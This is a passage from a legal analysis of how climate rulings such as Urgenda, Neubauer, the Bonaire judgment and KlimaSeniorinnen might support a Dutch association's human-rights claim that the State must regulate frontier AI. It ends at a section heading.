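The Supreme Court answered that each state must do "its part". It relied on the United Nations climate convention, which assigns responsibilities to every country, and on the general principle of international law that states must not harm one another. It also drew on the law of state responsibility. When several countries pollute the same river, each is responsible for what it discharges, even though none caused all the damage. If a court excused one country because its share of emissions was small, it would have to excuse almost every other country too, and nobody could enforce the duty. The Court of Appeal had pointed out that Urgenda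 could not bring all the other governments before a Dutch court.

The last reason was the physical fact that every tonne of carbon dioxide a country avoids emitting leaves more room in the carbon budget, so, in the court's words, "no reduction is negligible".

The argument about enforcement also applies to AI. Most governments could say that the leading developers are in other countries, and if judges accepted this defence, people outside a few countries would have no remedy. But no treaty allocates responsibility for AI risk, and the risk does not accumulate the way emissions do. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions by ten per cent reduces warming somewhat, whereas having ten per cent fewer unsafe models might make no difference if one of the remaining models is enough to cause a disaster.

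The association would therefore have to show a high degree of plausibility that a Dutch licence would protect people in the Netherlands. The Court of Appeal required only this in *Urgenda*, accepting that nobody could be certain the ordered cuts would work. A licence might plausibly prevent some misuse by people in the Netherlands, but it is much harder to see how it would stop a company in California from losing control of a model.

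The State also argued that businesses might move abroad if Dutch climate rules became stricter. The courts rejected this as unsupported, partly because other European countries were already doing more than the Netherlands. To answer the same argument about AI in this way, the association would need to show that neighbouring countries already license frontier models.

European law also helped Urgenda, because the EU treaties expressly allow member states to adopt stricter environmental measures than the Union requires. The AI Act, by contrast, is meant to create a single market with common rules, and it generally prevents member states from restricting the development or sale of AI systems unless the Act permits it. A Dutch licence might therefore be unlawful, and a Dutch judge will not order the State to break European law. This could defeat the association's main demand even if it won every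 human rights argument. An order to study the danger, or to prepare hospitals and power companies for AI-assisted attacks, would be much less vulnerable to this objection.

The wording of the claim raises a similar problem. Dutch courts may order the State to achieve a goal, even if that requires legislation, but they may not order legislation with specific content. The order in *Urgenda* stayed within that limit by setting a target, which the State met by the end of 2020. A court would probably refuse the association's demand for a licensing system as drafted.

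### The Bonaire judgment

On 28 January 2026 the District Court of The Hague decided Greenpeace's case about Bonaire, a Caribbean island that has been part of the Netherlands since 2010. It found that the State had breached Article 8 by doing too little both to cut emissions and to protect the islanders from climate change. It also found that the State had discriminated against them, in breach of Article 14 and Protocol No. 12 to the Convention. Tsampi explains in *From Vulnerability to Rights* that the European part of the country had had a coherent adaptation policy since 2016. Nearly ten years later Bonaire still had none, although the need there was more urgent.

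The judges started from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which they read as giving states little latitude over whether to cut emissions and what goals to set, and more over how to reach those goals. But the Strasbourg Court had said little about how to tell whether a target is adequate, so the District Court turned to the climate treaties, the International Court of Justice's opinion of July 2025 and the decisions of United Nations climate conferences. In one of those decisions, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees required global emissions to fall by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030. The judges treated this as an interim target that binds developed countries.

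Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt criticise that step in *The Bonaire Climate Case* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The International Court had said that conference decisions are binding only in limited instances, and the District Court did not explain why this was one of them. Their criticism matters for AI because governments have produced many declarations on it but few binding rules. If the Court of Appeal agrees with them, the association will find it harder to base a legal duty on summit statements.

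The District Court found the State's reasons for its existing targets insufficient but, unlike the judges in *Urgenda*, did not say what an adequate target would be. The State had not explained why Dutch emissions per person could fairly remain well above the global average allowance. It had no interim targets between 2030 and 2050, had not clearly calculated how much the country could still emit, and would probably miss its existing goals.

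The court gave the State eighteen months to put binding economy-wide emissions targets into national law, including interim targets up to 2050. The State must also disclose its remaining emission allowance, according to the law firm Wijn & Stael's *ESG litigation under the WAMCA*, and draw up an adaptation plan for Bonaire by 2030. The State may choose the figures and the means. Greenpeace had asked for much more, including an end to net emissions from Dutch territory by 2040, but the court dismissed that part of its claim. If the parties later disagree about compliance, another judge can review the new targets but cannot impose a specific reduction.

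The State appealed in April and asked to suspend its obligations in the meantime. On 24 November 2026 the Court of Appeal largely refused (Gore-Langton 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*), exempting only international aviation and shipping. According to Nieuws.nl's *Hof* (2026), the District Court should not have included those emissions because Greenpeace had made no demands about them. The appeal itself was still pending in early December.

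If the judgment survives, it offers the association a better model than *Urgenda* does. The association could ask the court to declare that the State's protection against AI catastrophes is inadequate, and to order binding safety standards within the same eighteen months while leaving their content to the legislature. The association would not have to specify a number. But the District Court could find the Dutch climate targets inadequate only because it had United Nations standards to compare them with. For AI, the association would have to persuade the judges to accept some other measure, perhaps the way the State treats comparable dangers. For example, the Netherlands requires permits for laboratories that genetically modify dangerous pathogens, and the association could ask why the State does not require one for an AI model that helps people do such work.

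The judgment is less encouraging about the right to life. The District Court accepted that Article 2 can apply in a collective action, but it decided the case under Article 8 because it saw no acute threat to the islanders' lives, even though parts of Bonaire could be under water by 2050. If other judges are as cautious, the association may have to rely mainly on Article 8. Its members have weaker evidence for that claim than the people of Bonaire, who were already living with unhealthy heat and more frequent flooding.

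The findings on adaptation may be easier to transfer to AI. The court criticised the State for having no integrated plan for Bonaire, starting serious local research only around 2017 and securing no funding for key measures. The association could investigate whether the Netherlands has a funded plan for AI-assisted attacks on its power grid or for an engineered outbreak. The State would point to its general plans for blackouts and pandemics, and the association would have to show how AI adds to those dangers in ways the plans don't cover.

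## Neubauer: present law that uses up future freedom

In *Urgenda*, Dutch judges ordered the State to protect people from climate change. In *Neubauer*, the German Constitutional Court protected people from drastic climate measures that a future government would have to impose if the present one did too little. A claimant could similarly argue that delay in regulating AI will reduce people's freedom even if a later government prevents a catastrophe.

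*Neubauer* is the usual name for *Climate Change* (2021), an order by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) on four constitutional complaints. Most of the complainants lived in Germany, and many were minors. Fifteen lived in Bangladesh or Nepal. They challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and fixed yearly emission amounts until then. For later years, it required little more than that the government set falling amounts by ordinance in 2025.

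### Why the claim about life and health failed

The complainants relied mainly on the state's duties of protection, above all its duty to protect life and physical integrity under Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The court agreed that this article obliges the state to protect people from climate change, whoever causes it. But it reviews compliance with such duties lightly because a duty to protect, unlike a prohibition, leaves parliament to choose among many policies that could satisfy it. The court finds a violation only if the state has taken no precautions, if its precautions are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal.

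Germany had done enough to pass that test. Parliament had adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 degrees and preferably to 1.5, and the Act aimed at climate neutrality by 2050. The judges accepted that the 55 per cent target might have been designed to limit warming only to 2 degrees. They also noted projections in two studies for public bodies that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51 or 52 per cent. But Germany could still make up the shortfall before 2030, and adaptation, such as flood protection and cooler cities, might keep the remaining danger to health within acceptable limits.

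A German claim that the state must protect lives from frontier AI would probably fail for the same reason. The government would point to the European Union's AI Act, and a claimant would have to show that the Act's rules on testing and reporting are completely inadequate or fall far short of what is needed. That is difficult while experts disagree about the danger. The freedom argument is attractive to claimants because it leads the court to examine the state's conduct more strictly.

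### How much the law left for after 2030

Carbon dioxide is virtually impossible to remove from the atmosphere on a large scale, and warming rises roughly in line with the total people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget. The IPCC estimated that, from 2018, the world could emit 420 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5 degrees of warming, or 1,170 gigatonnes for 2 degrees.

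The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a group of experts that advises the government, calculated a national carbon budget of 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards, based on limiting warming to 1.75 degrees. It gave Germany a share of the global budget equal to the country's 1.1 per cent share of the world's population.

The yearly amounts in the Act added up to about 7 gigatonnes by 2030, but they included methane and other gases that the Council's budget left out. Carbon dioxide made up about 88 per cent of German emissions, so the Act allowed roughly 6.2 gigatonnes of it. That would leave about half a gigatonne of the Council's budget for all the years after 2030. The court rounded more cautiously and said that less than one gigatonne would remain, before counting land use or Germany's share of international flights and shipping.

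In 2031, Germany would still be emitting almost half as much as in 1990, so what remained of its emissions budget would barely last a year. To keep to the budget, it would then have to stop nearly all emissions almost at once, while people still needed fossil fuels to travel, work and heat their homes. The complainants called this an "emergency stop". The court thought the necessary restrictions would hardly seem reasonable by present standards.

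Germany's budget of 6.7 gigatonnes was very uncertain. The IPCC warned that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could raise or lower its global budgets by 400 gigatonnes. Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that would be 4.4 gigatonnes, or two thirds of its budget. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* also points out that the court's reasoning cannot settle how to divide the remaining budget among states. An equal share per person is only one possible method, and the Basic Law does not prescribe any.

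For these reasons, the court did not treat 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact limit, and it did not find that the Act broke the constitutional duty to take climate action. But it considered the estimate reliable enough to show a serious risk to freedom, which parliament had to reduce. A claimant can therefore win with an estimate that is too uncertain to set an exact limit.

### Article 20a and the advance effect

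A shrinking carbon budget restricts freedom only if the government cannot freely exceed it. Article 20a of Germany's Basic Law limits the government's ability to do so. The article, as quoted in Albrecht (2024), *The German constitutional climate case*, requires the state to protect "the natural foundations of life and animals", mindful of its responsibility towards future generations. The court held that this includes a duty to stop global warming at some point. Because Parliament had written the Paris goal into the Act, the court treated that goal as what the duty currently requires. Parliament may change the goal, but it must do so openly and justify any weaker one.

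Article 20a carries more weight as warming gets worse, but it does not automatically override other interests. It also does not give individuals a right to sue. The complainants could rely on it only because it would later force the state to restrict their freedom, which the Basic Law protects very broadly.

The emissions that the Act allowed would permanently use up part of the budget, and the constitution would then require stricter limits on later emissions. The court called this an advance interference-like effect. The restrictions would come later, but the present law already partly determined how severe they would be, so the state had to justify them now, while it could still change course. The court said that one generation may not use most of the budget while making fairly mild emissions cuts if this forces the next to make drastic ones.

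This reasoning also made it easier for the complainants to show that the law affected them personally. They relied on their own future freedom, not on the rights of people not yet born, and it did not matter that almost everyone in Germany was in the same position. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument because German climate restrictions would never apply to them. The court dismissed a complaint by two environmental associations as inadmissible. To bring a similar case in Germany, the association in the example claim would have to find individuals to complain in their own names.

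The order demanded less than the reasoning might suggest. The court left the 2030 target in place and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the path after 2030 in more detail. It reasoned that early notice would make later limits less painful. If people know that transport emissions will be tightly limited from a certain year, companies can develop alternatives and workers can choose where to live accordingly.

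### Eleven complaints without a budget

Young people from ten German states then tried to use *Neubauer* against their state legislatures. Clean Energy Wire's *Constitutional court declines to accept climate cases against state legislatures* reports that the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe supported and financed the complaints. Some challenged state climate laws, and others challenged the lack of a law setting out a path for cutting emissions. In January 2022, three judges unanimously refused to admit any of the eleven complaints.

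The Bundesverfassungsgericht explained that a law on emissions has an advance effect only if the legislature that made it must itself keep within an emissions budget. The budget need only be "roughly recognisable", according to the court's English summary, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022). Germany as a whole had such a budget, but Saxony and Bavaria did not. The Basic Law also requires the states to protect the climate, but neither it nor federal law said how much each state had to cut. The federal parliament could divide the cuts by economic sector instead of by state. Emissions in Saxony therefore did not use up any amount that Saxony was legally required to save.

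The judges added that a complaint must generally challenge the whole body of rules on permitted emissions, because a single measure rarely shifts an excessive burden into the future by itself. They left open whether a legislature's inaction can have an advance effect. A claimant suing over the lack of an AI licensing law would need a court to hold that it can.

They also insisted that this is a defensive right, even though it resembles a duty of protection. It protects people from restrictions that the state itself will later impose. This is a problem for some arguments about AI.

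### The pending complaints

Parliament amended the Climate Change Act after *Neubauer*, but a later amendment removed the separate targets for each sector. The campaign groups Greenpeace and Germanwatch have challenged the weakened Act together with 54,584 other complainants, according to Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024, updated July 2026). The federal government opposes the complaint. The court had not ruled on it by February 2026, according to the Forum Recht Foundation's *On the Role of Courts in Climate Protection* (2026).

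Two more complaints followed in the autumn. Deutsche Umwelthilfe and four young tenants challenged a new buildings law that again allows owners to install oil and gas heating (Kirchner 2026, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*). On 30 November, the environmental group BUND announced a complaint with several individuals, including three schoolchildren aged 12 to 15. They object to the same buildings law, to subsidies for new gas power stations, and to a law that lets most industries capture their carbon dioxide and store it underground. One of their lawyers said they wanted to show for the first time how a retreat from phasing out fossil fuels affects an individual's freedom (Jendrischik 2026, *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*).

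The autumn complaints concern particular laws, so they will probably test the rule that complainants must challenge the emissions framework as a whole. If the court relaxes that rule, a single gap in AI regulation will become easier to challenge. But the climate complainants can rely on a national carbon budget, so even a victory for them would not show that the doctrine works without one.

### An argument about AI and future freedom

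To adapt *Neubauer*, a claimant in an AI case has to identify something that present policy uses up and nobody can restore. The best candidate is probably the state's chance to control dangerous models through the companies that make them.

Few companies can train a frontier model, so a state can regulate them without interfering much with anyone else. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the company cannot get them back. If the model later turns out to be able to help people make a biological weapon, the state has to control its users instead. It might monitor who rents powerful computers, restrict sales of laboratory equipment or search private devices. These measures could affect millions of people who had nothing to do with the release. On this argument, the state is making such restrictions unavoidable by allowing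 companies to publish untested models.

Dependence on AI could make the burden heavier. If hospitals and banks rely on a system that proves dangerous, an emergency shutdown will harm far more people than it would have before they adopted it. A state that had required testing earlier might have avoided the shutdown or given people time to prepare an alternative.

A different version concerns irreversible decisions. If companies and public bodies let AI systems run essential services until people no longer know how to run them, later generations may lose any real choice about how those services work. The extreme case would be losing control of a highly capable system.

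### Would the argument succeed?

Publishing dangerous model weights, like emitting carbon dioxide, is irreversible. But the danger does not accumulate the way emissions do, so nobody can add up past releases and calculate how many more are safe. Dependence on AI systems is an even weaker parallel because it can be reversed. A hospital, for example, can train its staff to work without them.

The claimant would find it even harder to show that the law makes the later restrictions inevitable. If a published model proved dangerous, the state would have to protect people's lives, and in 2022 the court did mention duties of protection alongside Article 20a as a source of the burden on future freedom. But those duties let the state choose its means. It could stockpile vaccines, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, before it started searching private devices. Harsh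 restrictions might be likely, but the law would not already require them. In this respect an AI claimant is worse off than the young people in Saxony, who could at least point to a budget for Germany as a whole.

Parliament could strengthen the argument by setting a legal limit on the AI risk it will accept. In *Neubauer*, the court held parliament to the climate goal it had chosen, although the constitution gave that goal its special force. Without some limit, judges would have to invent one before they could say that present policy was using it up.

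Another objection is that regulation restricts freedom now. A licensing system limits what developers may sell and perhaps what researchers may study, and both groups have fundamental rights too. Climate policy also restricts present freedom, but Germany has to end nearly all its emissions sooner or later, so the dispute in *Neubauer* was about how to spread an unavoidable burden over time. With AI, the burden may never arise. If the feared models prove harmless or easy to control, early licensing will have restricted people for nothing. The claimant can answer that testing a few companies' products is a minor restriction if it avoids much harsher controls on everyone. This is a reasonable argument for a policy, but it depends on how likely the harsher controls are, which the carbon arithmetic had largely settled in *Neubauer*.

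Article 20a covers very few of the dangers of AI. An AI-designed disease that destroyed crops or livestock would arguably threaten the natural foundations of life, and emissions from data centres fall under the duty to protect the climate. An attack on a power grid, or a loss of human control over software, does not naturally fit the article's wording. In those cases, a claimant also could not use the special duty of care that the court derived from Article 20a, which requires parliament to consider sufficiently reliable indications of serious or irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. For dangers to human life, the claimant would have to rely on older decisions, such as the one on the Kalkar nuclear reactor.

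The version about irreversible decisions has a separate defect because the defensive right does not apply if an AI system or a private company, rather than the state, takes away people's choices. The claimant would then have to rely on the state's duty of protection, and the claim based on that duty failed in *Neubauer*.

The court cited its decisions on the rescue of the euro when it discussed how to distribute freedom across generations. In those cases, voters could complain that parliament was giving away control of the national budget that later parliaments would need. By analogy, voters might object if the state irrevocably handed its own decisions to an AI system. But that complaint would be about how the state uses AI and would not oblige the state to license private developers.

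### What the association could use

The remedy in *Neubauer* may be more useful to the association than the doctrine. The court told parliament to give people earlier and clearer notice of what would follow after 2030, but did not demand deeper cuts before then. For AI, parliament could specify in advance which test results would lead to which restrictions. For example, if an independent laboratory found that a model gave substantial help to people making biological weapons, its developer would have to withdraw it within days, and hospitals that used it would switch to a backup. Such a law would restrict little until the danger appeared and would give everyone time to prepare.

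The association would still need a legal basis for that order in the Netherlands. Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the Dutch constitution, so the association would probably have to rely on Article 8 of the Convention. Article 8 protects some personal autonomy as part of private life, but the Convention has no equivalent of Germany's general freedom of action, which covers almost anything a person may want to do. Intrusive searches of homes and devices would clearly affect Article 8 rights, but limits on buying computer chips or using a popular AI model might not.

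A Dutch judge is therefore unlikely to base a ruling mainly on intertemporal freedom. The association could still use the idea to answer the State's argument that it can wait until the risks are clearer. The Dutch Supreme Court also reasoned in *Urgenda* that postponing emissions cuts would make later measures more drastic, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht cited that passage. The association could ask the State which controls would still be available after a dangerous model had spread, and how much they would restrict people who had never used it. If the State had not considered this, its decision to wait would be harder to defend as due diligence.

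## KlimaSeniorinnen: who may sue in Strasbourg and what the state owes

If the association loses in the Dutch courts, it has four months from the final judgment to complain to the Strasbourg Court. Even if it never does, Dutch judges will read Article 8 in light of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Strasbourg Court's fullest account of what a state owes people who face a long-term danger. That judgment allowed associations to bring climate cases in Strasbourg but made it very hard for individuals to do so.

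### The case against Switzerland

The KlimaSeniorinnen, or "climate seniors", are a Swiss non-profit association of more than 2,000 women whose average age is 73. The association and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to do more about climate change, because heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women. A government department rejected their request without examining its substance, and two courts upheld the decision. The judges thought climate change did not affect the four women intensely enough and that there was still some time to keep warming below the critical limit. They considered it unnecessary to decide whether the association could sue.

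On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* as a Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, its most authoritative formation. By sixteen votes to one, the judges held that the association could complain and that Switzerland had violated Article 8. They found unanimously that Switzerland had also violated the association's right of access to a court under Article 6. They rejected the four women's complaints under Articles 2 and 8 unanimously, and their Article 6 complaint by sixteen votes to one. They did not decide whether Article 2 applied to the association's complaint, but said it was questionable whether the Swiss failings were life-threatening enough.

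### Two entry tests

The victim requirement is meant to bar the *actio popularis*, a complaint brought purely in the public interest. But climate change affects everyone to some degree, so almost anyone could claim to be a victim. The judges feared that a generous rule would turn the courts into a general means of changing climate policy. But a very strict rule might leave people with no recourse even against obvious government failures.

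For individuals, they settled on two conditions:

1. The applicant must have a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change. The consequences of the government's action or inaction for that person, or the risk of them, must be significant in level and severity.
2. There must be a pressing need to protect that person individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

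The Court called this threshold "especially high". It considers, among other things, how probable and how distant the harm is, whether the risk is local or general, and what makes the applicant vulnerable.

The four women's claims show how high the threshold for victim status is. The Court accepted that heatwaves are associated with more deaths and illness among older women, but belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough to meet the threshold. Three of the women supplied medical records and described how they coped in hot weather. The judges found that none had a critical condition that she could not manage with the help available in Switzerland or with reasonable personal precautions. The fourth had asthma, but she said she had never seen a doctor about heatwaves.

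An association has to meet three different conditions:

1. It must be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there.
2. It must pursue a dedicated purpose, in accordance with its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in the country. This can include collective action against the threats of climate change.
3. It must be genuinely qualified and representative to act for members or others in the country whose lives, health or well-being face specific threats from climate change, or whom it already harms.

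The Court also considers whether the association is non-profit, what it does, who its members are, how openly it governs itself, and whether granting it standing would serve the proper administration of justice. The association does not have to show that any of its members would pass the individual test, so the KlimaSeniorinnen could win on behalf of women who could not have complained themselves. In law the association is their representative rather than a victim, because it has no health of its own that could be harmed.

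### What Article 8 requires

The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 gives people a right to have the state protect them effectively against serious harm from climate change, whether to their lives and health or to their well-being and quality of life. States must therefore reduce their emissions with a view to reaching net neutrality within, in principle, three decades. To judge whether a state is doing enough, the Court asks whether its authorities have had due regard to the need to:

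1. set a target date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget for the period until then, or quantify future emissions in an equivalent way;
2. set interim targets and pathways that are capable, in principle, of meeting the national goals in time;
3. provide evidence that they have met the targets or are on the way to meeting them;
4. keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
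5. act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner, when they make and carry out the rules.

The Court assesses a state's compliance as a whole, so a single shortcoming does not necessarily put the state in breach. States must also adapt to the most severe or imminent effects of climate change, publish the information important to their climate policy and give affected people a way to have their views considered.

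The Bonaire judges relied on this judgment's distinction between aims, over which states have little latitude, and means, over which they have wide latitude. The Court narrowed the margin of appreciation on aims partly because the threat is grave and partly because governments have already committed to carbon neutrality.

Switzerland fell short on its climate aims. Its law required a 20 per cent cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020, although the government had assessed in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40 per cent. Average emissions between 2013 and 2020 were only about 11 per cent below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a stricter law in 2021, and parliament then passed a stopgap that ran until 2024. A new Climate Act set a target of net zero by 2050, but its interim targets began only in 2031, leaving none for 2025 to 2030. The Swiss government also had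 no carbon budget and argued that there was no established method for calculating a national one. The judges preferred the reasoning in *Neubauer*, where the German court had rejected a similar argument. They were not convinced that a country could regulate its emissions effectively without quantifying them.

The Court left Switzerland to set its own carbon budget and choose its own measures, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states.

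The licensing system the association wants is a means, so the Dutch State would have wide latitude to choose something else. The association would do better to argue that the State has no adequate aims, for example because it has never said what level of catastrophic risk from AI it will accept or when protection must be in place. But the Court gave states less latitude on aims by relying on commitments they had accepted, and the Dutch State would answer that it has made no comparable commitment about AI. The older duty to regulate dangerous activities may help the association more, because the Court repeated in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, this time under Article 8, that the rules for such activities must cover licensing and supervision.

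### A limited right to a court

The finding under Article 6 requires national courts to hear only some claims like the association's. Article 6 entitles people to a court ruling on rights they already have under national law, but not to challenge legislation as such. Most of the KlimaSeniorinnen's claim in Switzerland asked for new laws and so fell outside the article. The rest asked the authorities to carry out measures needed to meet the existing 20 per cent target, and the European Court of Human Rights held that the Swiss courts should have engaged seriously with that part. It added that if future harm is real and highly probable, a court should not refuse to hear a claim merely because the harm is not imminent.

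Because the association wants a new licensing law, Article 6 would be of little use if a Dutch court refused to hear its case. The association could add a complaint that the State is neglecting rules already in force. The AI Act would suit this complaint poorly because the European Commission, not the Netherlands, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Cybersecurity rules for hospitals and power companies would suit it better. Even then, the State would deny that a catastrophe is "highly probable", and few AI experts would say it is.

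The only dissenter, Judge Tim Eicke, shared the majority's view of how urgent climate change is and agreed, for more orthodox reasons, that Switzerland had violated Article 6. But he thought the majority had gone well beyond the permissible limits of interpretation by expanding victim status and creating a new right with no basis in the Convention. Lawyers for the Dutch State would surely use his opinion, because the association would be asking the Court to go even further.

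### Applicants since KlimaSeniorinnen

On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by Damien Carême, a former mayor of the French coastal town of Grande-Synthe (*Carême v. France*, 2024). He said floods were likely to reach his house by 2040. France's highest administrative court had allowed the town to sue but not Carême, since nobody could know where he would be living by then. At the hearing in Strasbourg, he admitted that he had moved to Brussels and no longer owned or rented a home in Grande-Synthe. The judges said almost anyone could have a legitimate reason to feel anxious about the future effects of climate change, so anxiety alone was not enough to bring a complaint. Carême also could not complain on the town's behalf, because the Court treats municipalities as part of the state. For the same reason, a Dutch city that feared an AI-assisted attack on its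 hospitals could not complain to the Court.

Later applicants have done no better. In May 2025, committees of three judges rejected two complaints by Italians, *De Conto* and *Uricchio*. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *New ECtHR Climate Cases* (2025), these were the first climate cases the Court had assigned to a committee instead of the Grand Chamber.

In *Engels and Others v. Germany* (2025), another committee of the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by nine young Germans about the climate law that parliament had amended after *Neubauer*. It found their account of heatwaves, floods and polluted lake water too general, and said they had not shown any specific vulnerability. The applicants had also argued that using up the carbon budget would force radical restrictions on their freedoms under Article 8. The committee recorded this argument but did not discuss it, because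 it rejected the whole complaint on other grounds. For the association, this is a poor sign for any attempt to argue intertemporal freedom in Strasbourg. The Strasbourg court treats the fact that applicants share their position with almost everyone else as a reason to turn them away, which the German court did not do in *Neubauer*.

*Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* (2025) is the closest of these cases to the example claim, because the applicants demanded a particular measure. Three Austrians and the environmental association Global 2000 asked a minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels from fixed dates, such as 2040 for aviation fuel, or to take other equally effective measures. She replied that the Trade Act, on which they relied, gave her no such power, and the Austrian courts agreed. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected their complaint. One applicant, born in 1940,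 said he had heart disease but sent no medical evidence. Another, aged 28, relied on the many years of warming ahead of her, and the third was a farmer who feared drought.

The judges did not decide whether Global 2000 had standing, because its complaint failed anyway. They held that Article 8 does not guarantee a particular measure by a particular authority under a law of the applicant's choosing. Global 2000 had also relied on a report by a government-owned agency, which found that existing measures would cut the relevant emissions by 27 per cent by 2030, while European Union law required 48 per cent. The Court accepted the agency's finding but said that citing it alone was not enough for an overall assessment of Austria's framework. It gave particular weight to the fact that Global 2000 had not said it had tried any other remedy.

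The association should therefore complain to Strasbourg that the Dutch rules as a whole fail to protect people, not that the Netherlands has refused to license AI models. It should go through those rules in detail, because one alarming report by a government adviser would not be enough to support the complaint.

Peters's *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims* (2026) attributes the growing number of failed cases largely to the Court's restrictive reading of the victim requirement. But the Court does not seem to have tightened that requirement since 2024. Verfassungsblog's *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) concludes that in *Fliegenschnee* the Court neither demanded more than before nor retreated from *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

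Müllner, an Austrian with multiple sclerosis, has the best chance of any applicant so far. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) discusses his case. Heat makes his symptoms worse, and above 25 degrees he needs an electric wheelchair to move about. He lodged his complaint in March 2021. It was still pending in June 2026 despite its priority status, and there seems to have been no ruling since. He clearly satisfies the first condition better than the KlimaSeniorinnen's members did. On the second, Austria could still argue that cooling and other help would protect him well enough.

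Austria's defence in *Müllner* also matters for AI. Under the *Bosphorus* presumption, the Strasbourg Court presumes that a state respects the Convention when it is only carrying out its obligations under European Union law. Austria says that the presumption should apply because it complies with the Union's climate targets. Müllner replies that those targets are minimums that Austria is free to exceed. The Dutch State could make a stronger version of Austria's argument about the AI Act, because the Act often prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. The presumption would not help the State where it remains free to act, for instance in preparing hospitals for an engineered outbreak.

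### Could an individual complain about AI?

The Court wrote its two conditions for climate cases, so an individual who complained about AI would probably face its ordinary rule on future harm, which is hardly more generous. The Court accepts complaints about future harm only in highly exceptional circumstances, and the applicant must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence", not just suspicion or conjecture, that a violation is likely to affect him or her personally.

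Nobody could meet this standard in a claim about loss of control. If an AI system escaped human control and caused a global catastrophe, no one in the Netherlands would have an obvious reason to expect more harm than anyone else there. Carême's fear did not distinguish him from other people, and fear of such a catastrophe would not distinguish anyone either. According to the ECHR Blog (2025), when young applicants in a Norwegian case claimed to suffer from climate anxiety, the Court noted that it had no medical certificates confirming the diagnosis or its severity. A psychiatrist's report about a patient's dread of AI might answer that objection, but it would not prove that the danger is real.

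Misuse is more promising, because some people would suffer much more than others. If attackers used AI to shut down the power grid for several days, a woman who needs an electric ventilator to breathe at home could die, while her neighbours would merely be cold. Her doctors could document this risk. But a generator or a spare battery would greatly reduce it, and the Court would ask why she did not have one. Her complaint would be strongest if she had asked the authorities for backup power and they had refused. However, it would then be a complaint about backup power, which the State could settle without regulating AI.

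An engineered disease would threaten an organ transplant patient more than most people, and reasonable precautions might not be enough to protect them. The drugs that stop the body from rejecting a new organ also weaken its defences against infection, and vaccines often work less well in people who take them. But the patient's claim would be weaker on probability, because Switzerland had already had deadly heatwaves when the four women complained, whereas nobody can show that an AI-assisted outbreak is likely, let alone that it would reach a given patient.

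The Court has sometimes accepted that exposure to a serious risk is enough for Article 8 to apply, even before anything has gone wrong, as in *Hardy and Maile v. United Kingdom* (2012), which concerned liquefied natural gas terminals. But those applicants lived near the terminals, whereas the risks from an AI model do not fall mainly on people who live near its servers.

The strongest individual applicant would be someone whom AI had already harmed. *KlimaSeniorinnen* did not change the ordinary rules for people who have suffered a specific loss. If criminals used an AI model to disable a Dutch hospital and a patient died because surgeons could not operate, close relatives could complain under Article 2 that the State had no adequate rules to prevent such an attack. The Court would concentrate on that attack, so a victory might improve cybersecurity without changing how frontier models are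 regulated. A case that can be brought only after harm has occurred would also come too late for a danger that people may not survive.

### Could an AI safety association complain?

If the Court extended its climate standing rule to AI, the association would have a reasonable chance of meeting it. It is lawfully established in the Netherlands and has several thousand members there, more than the KlimaSeniorinnen had. In *Fliegenschnee*, the Court accepted that Global 2000 existed to protect the environment but could not tell whether it also defended human rights, because the group had sent neither its statutes nor detailed information about its members. The Dutch association's statutes refer to protecting people from catastrophic harm by AI. It should amend them to mention its members' rights to life and private life, preferably well before it sues, and send the Court the statutes with its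 accounts and membership figures.

The third condition is harder to meet. The KlimaSeniorinnen represented a group that scientists had identified as particularly vulnerable to heat, while the association's members are ordinary residents who worry about AI. The judges might say that such people face no "specific threats". The association could recruit people who depend on medical equipment or have weak immune systems, and present evidence about what an attack or an outbreak would do to them. No member would have to qualify individually as a victim. But the association would have to show that the threat to them was more than speculative, and recruiting vulnerable members would not make an attack more likely.

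If the Court keeps the rule for climate cases only, older case law will apply, and under it an association generally cannot complain about dangers to its members' health. The Court has made exceptions, including one in 2014, when it let a Romanian organisation complain on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu, a young man with severe disabilities who had died in a psychiatric hospital and had no relatives to act for him. The association's members are alive and can complain for themselves, though they would almost certainly fail. In practice, the Dutch Supreme Court would then make the final decision on the State's duty to prevent a loss of control over AI.

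## Whether the court's special rules for climate change could extend to AI

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Strasbourg Court allowed an association to bring a complaint because the court considered climate change unlike any environmental problem it had dealt with before. The association in the example claim would have to persuade the judges that AI deserves the same treatment. Its chances depend on how many of the court's reasons for making new rules for climate change also apply to AI.

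### Why climate change got its own rules

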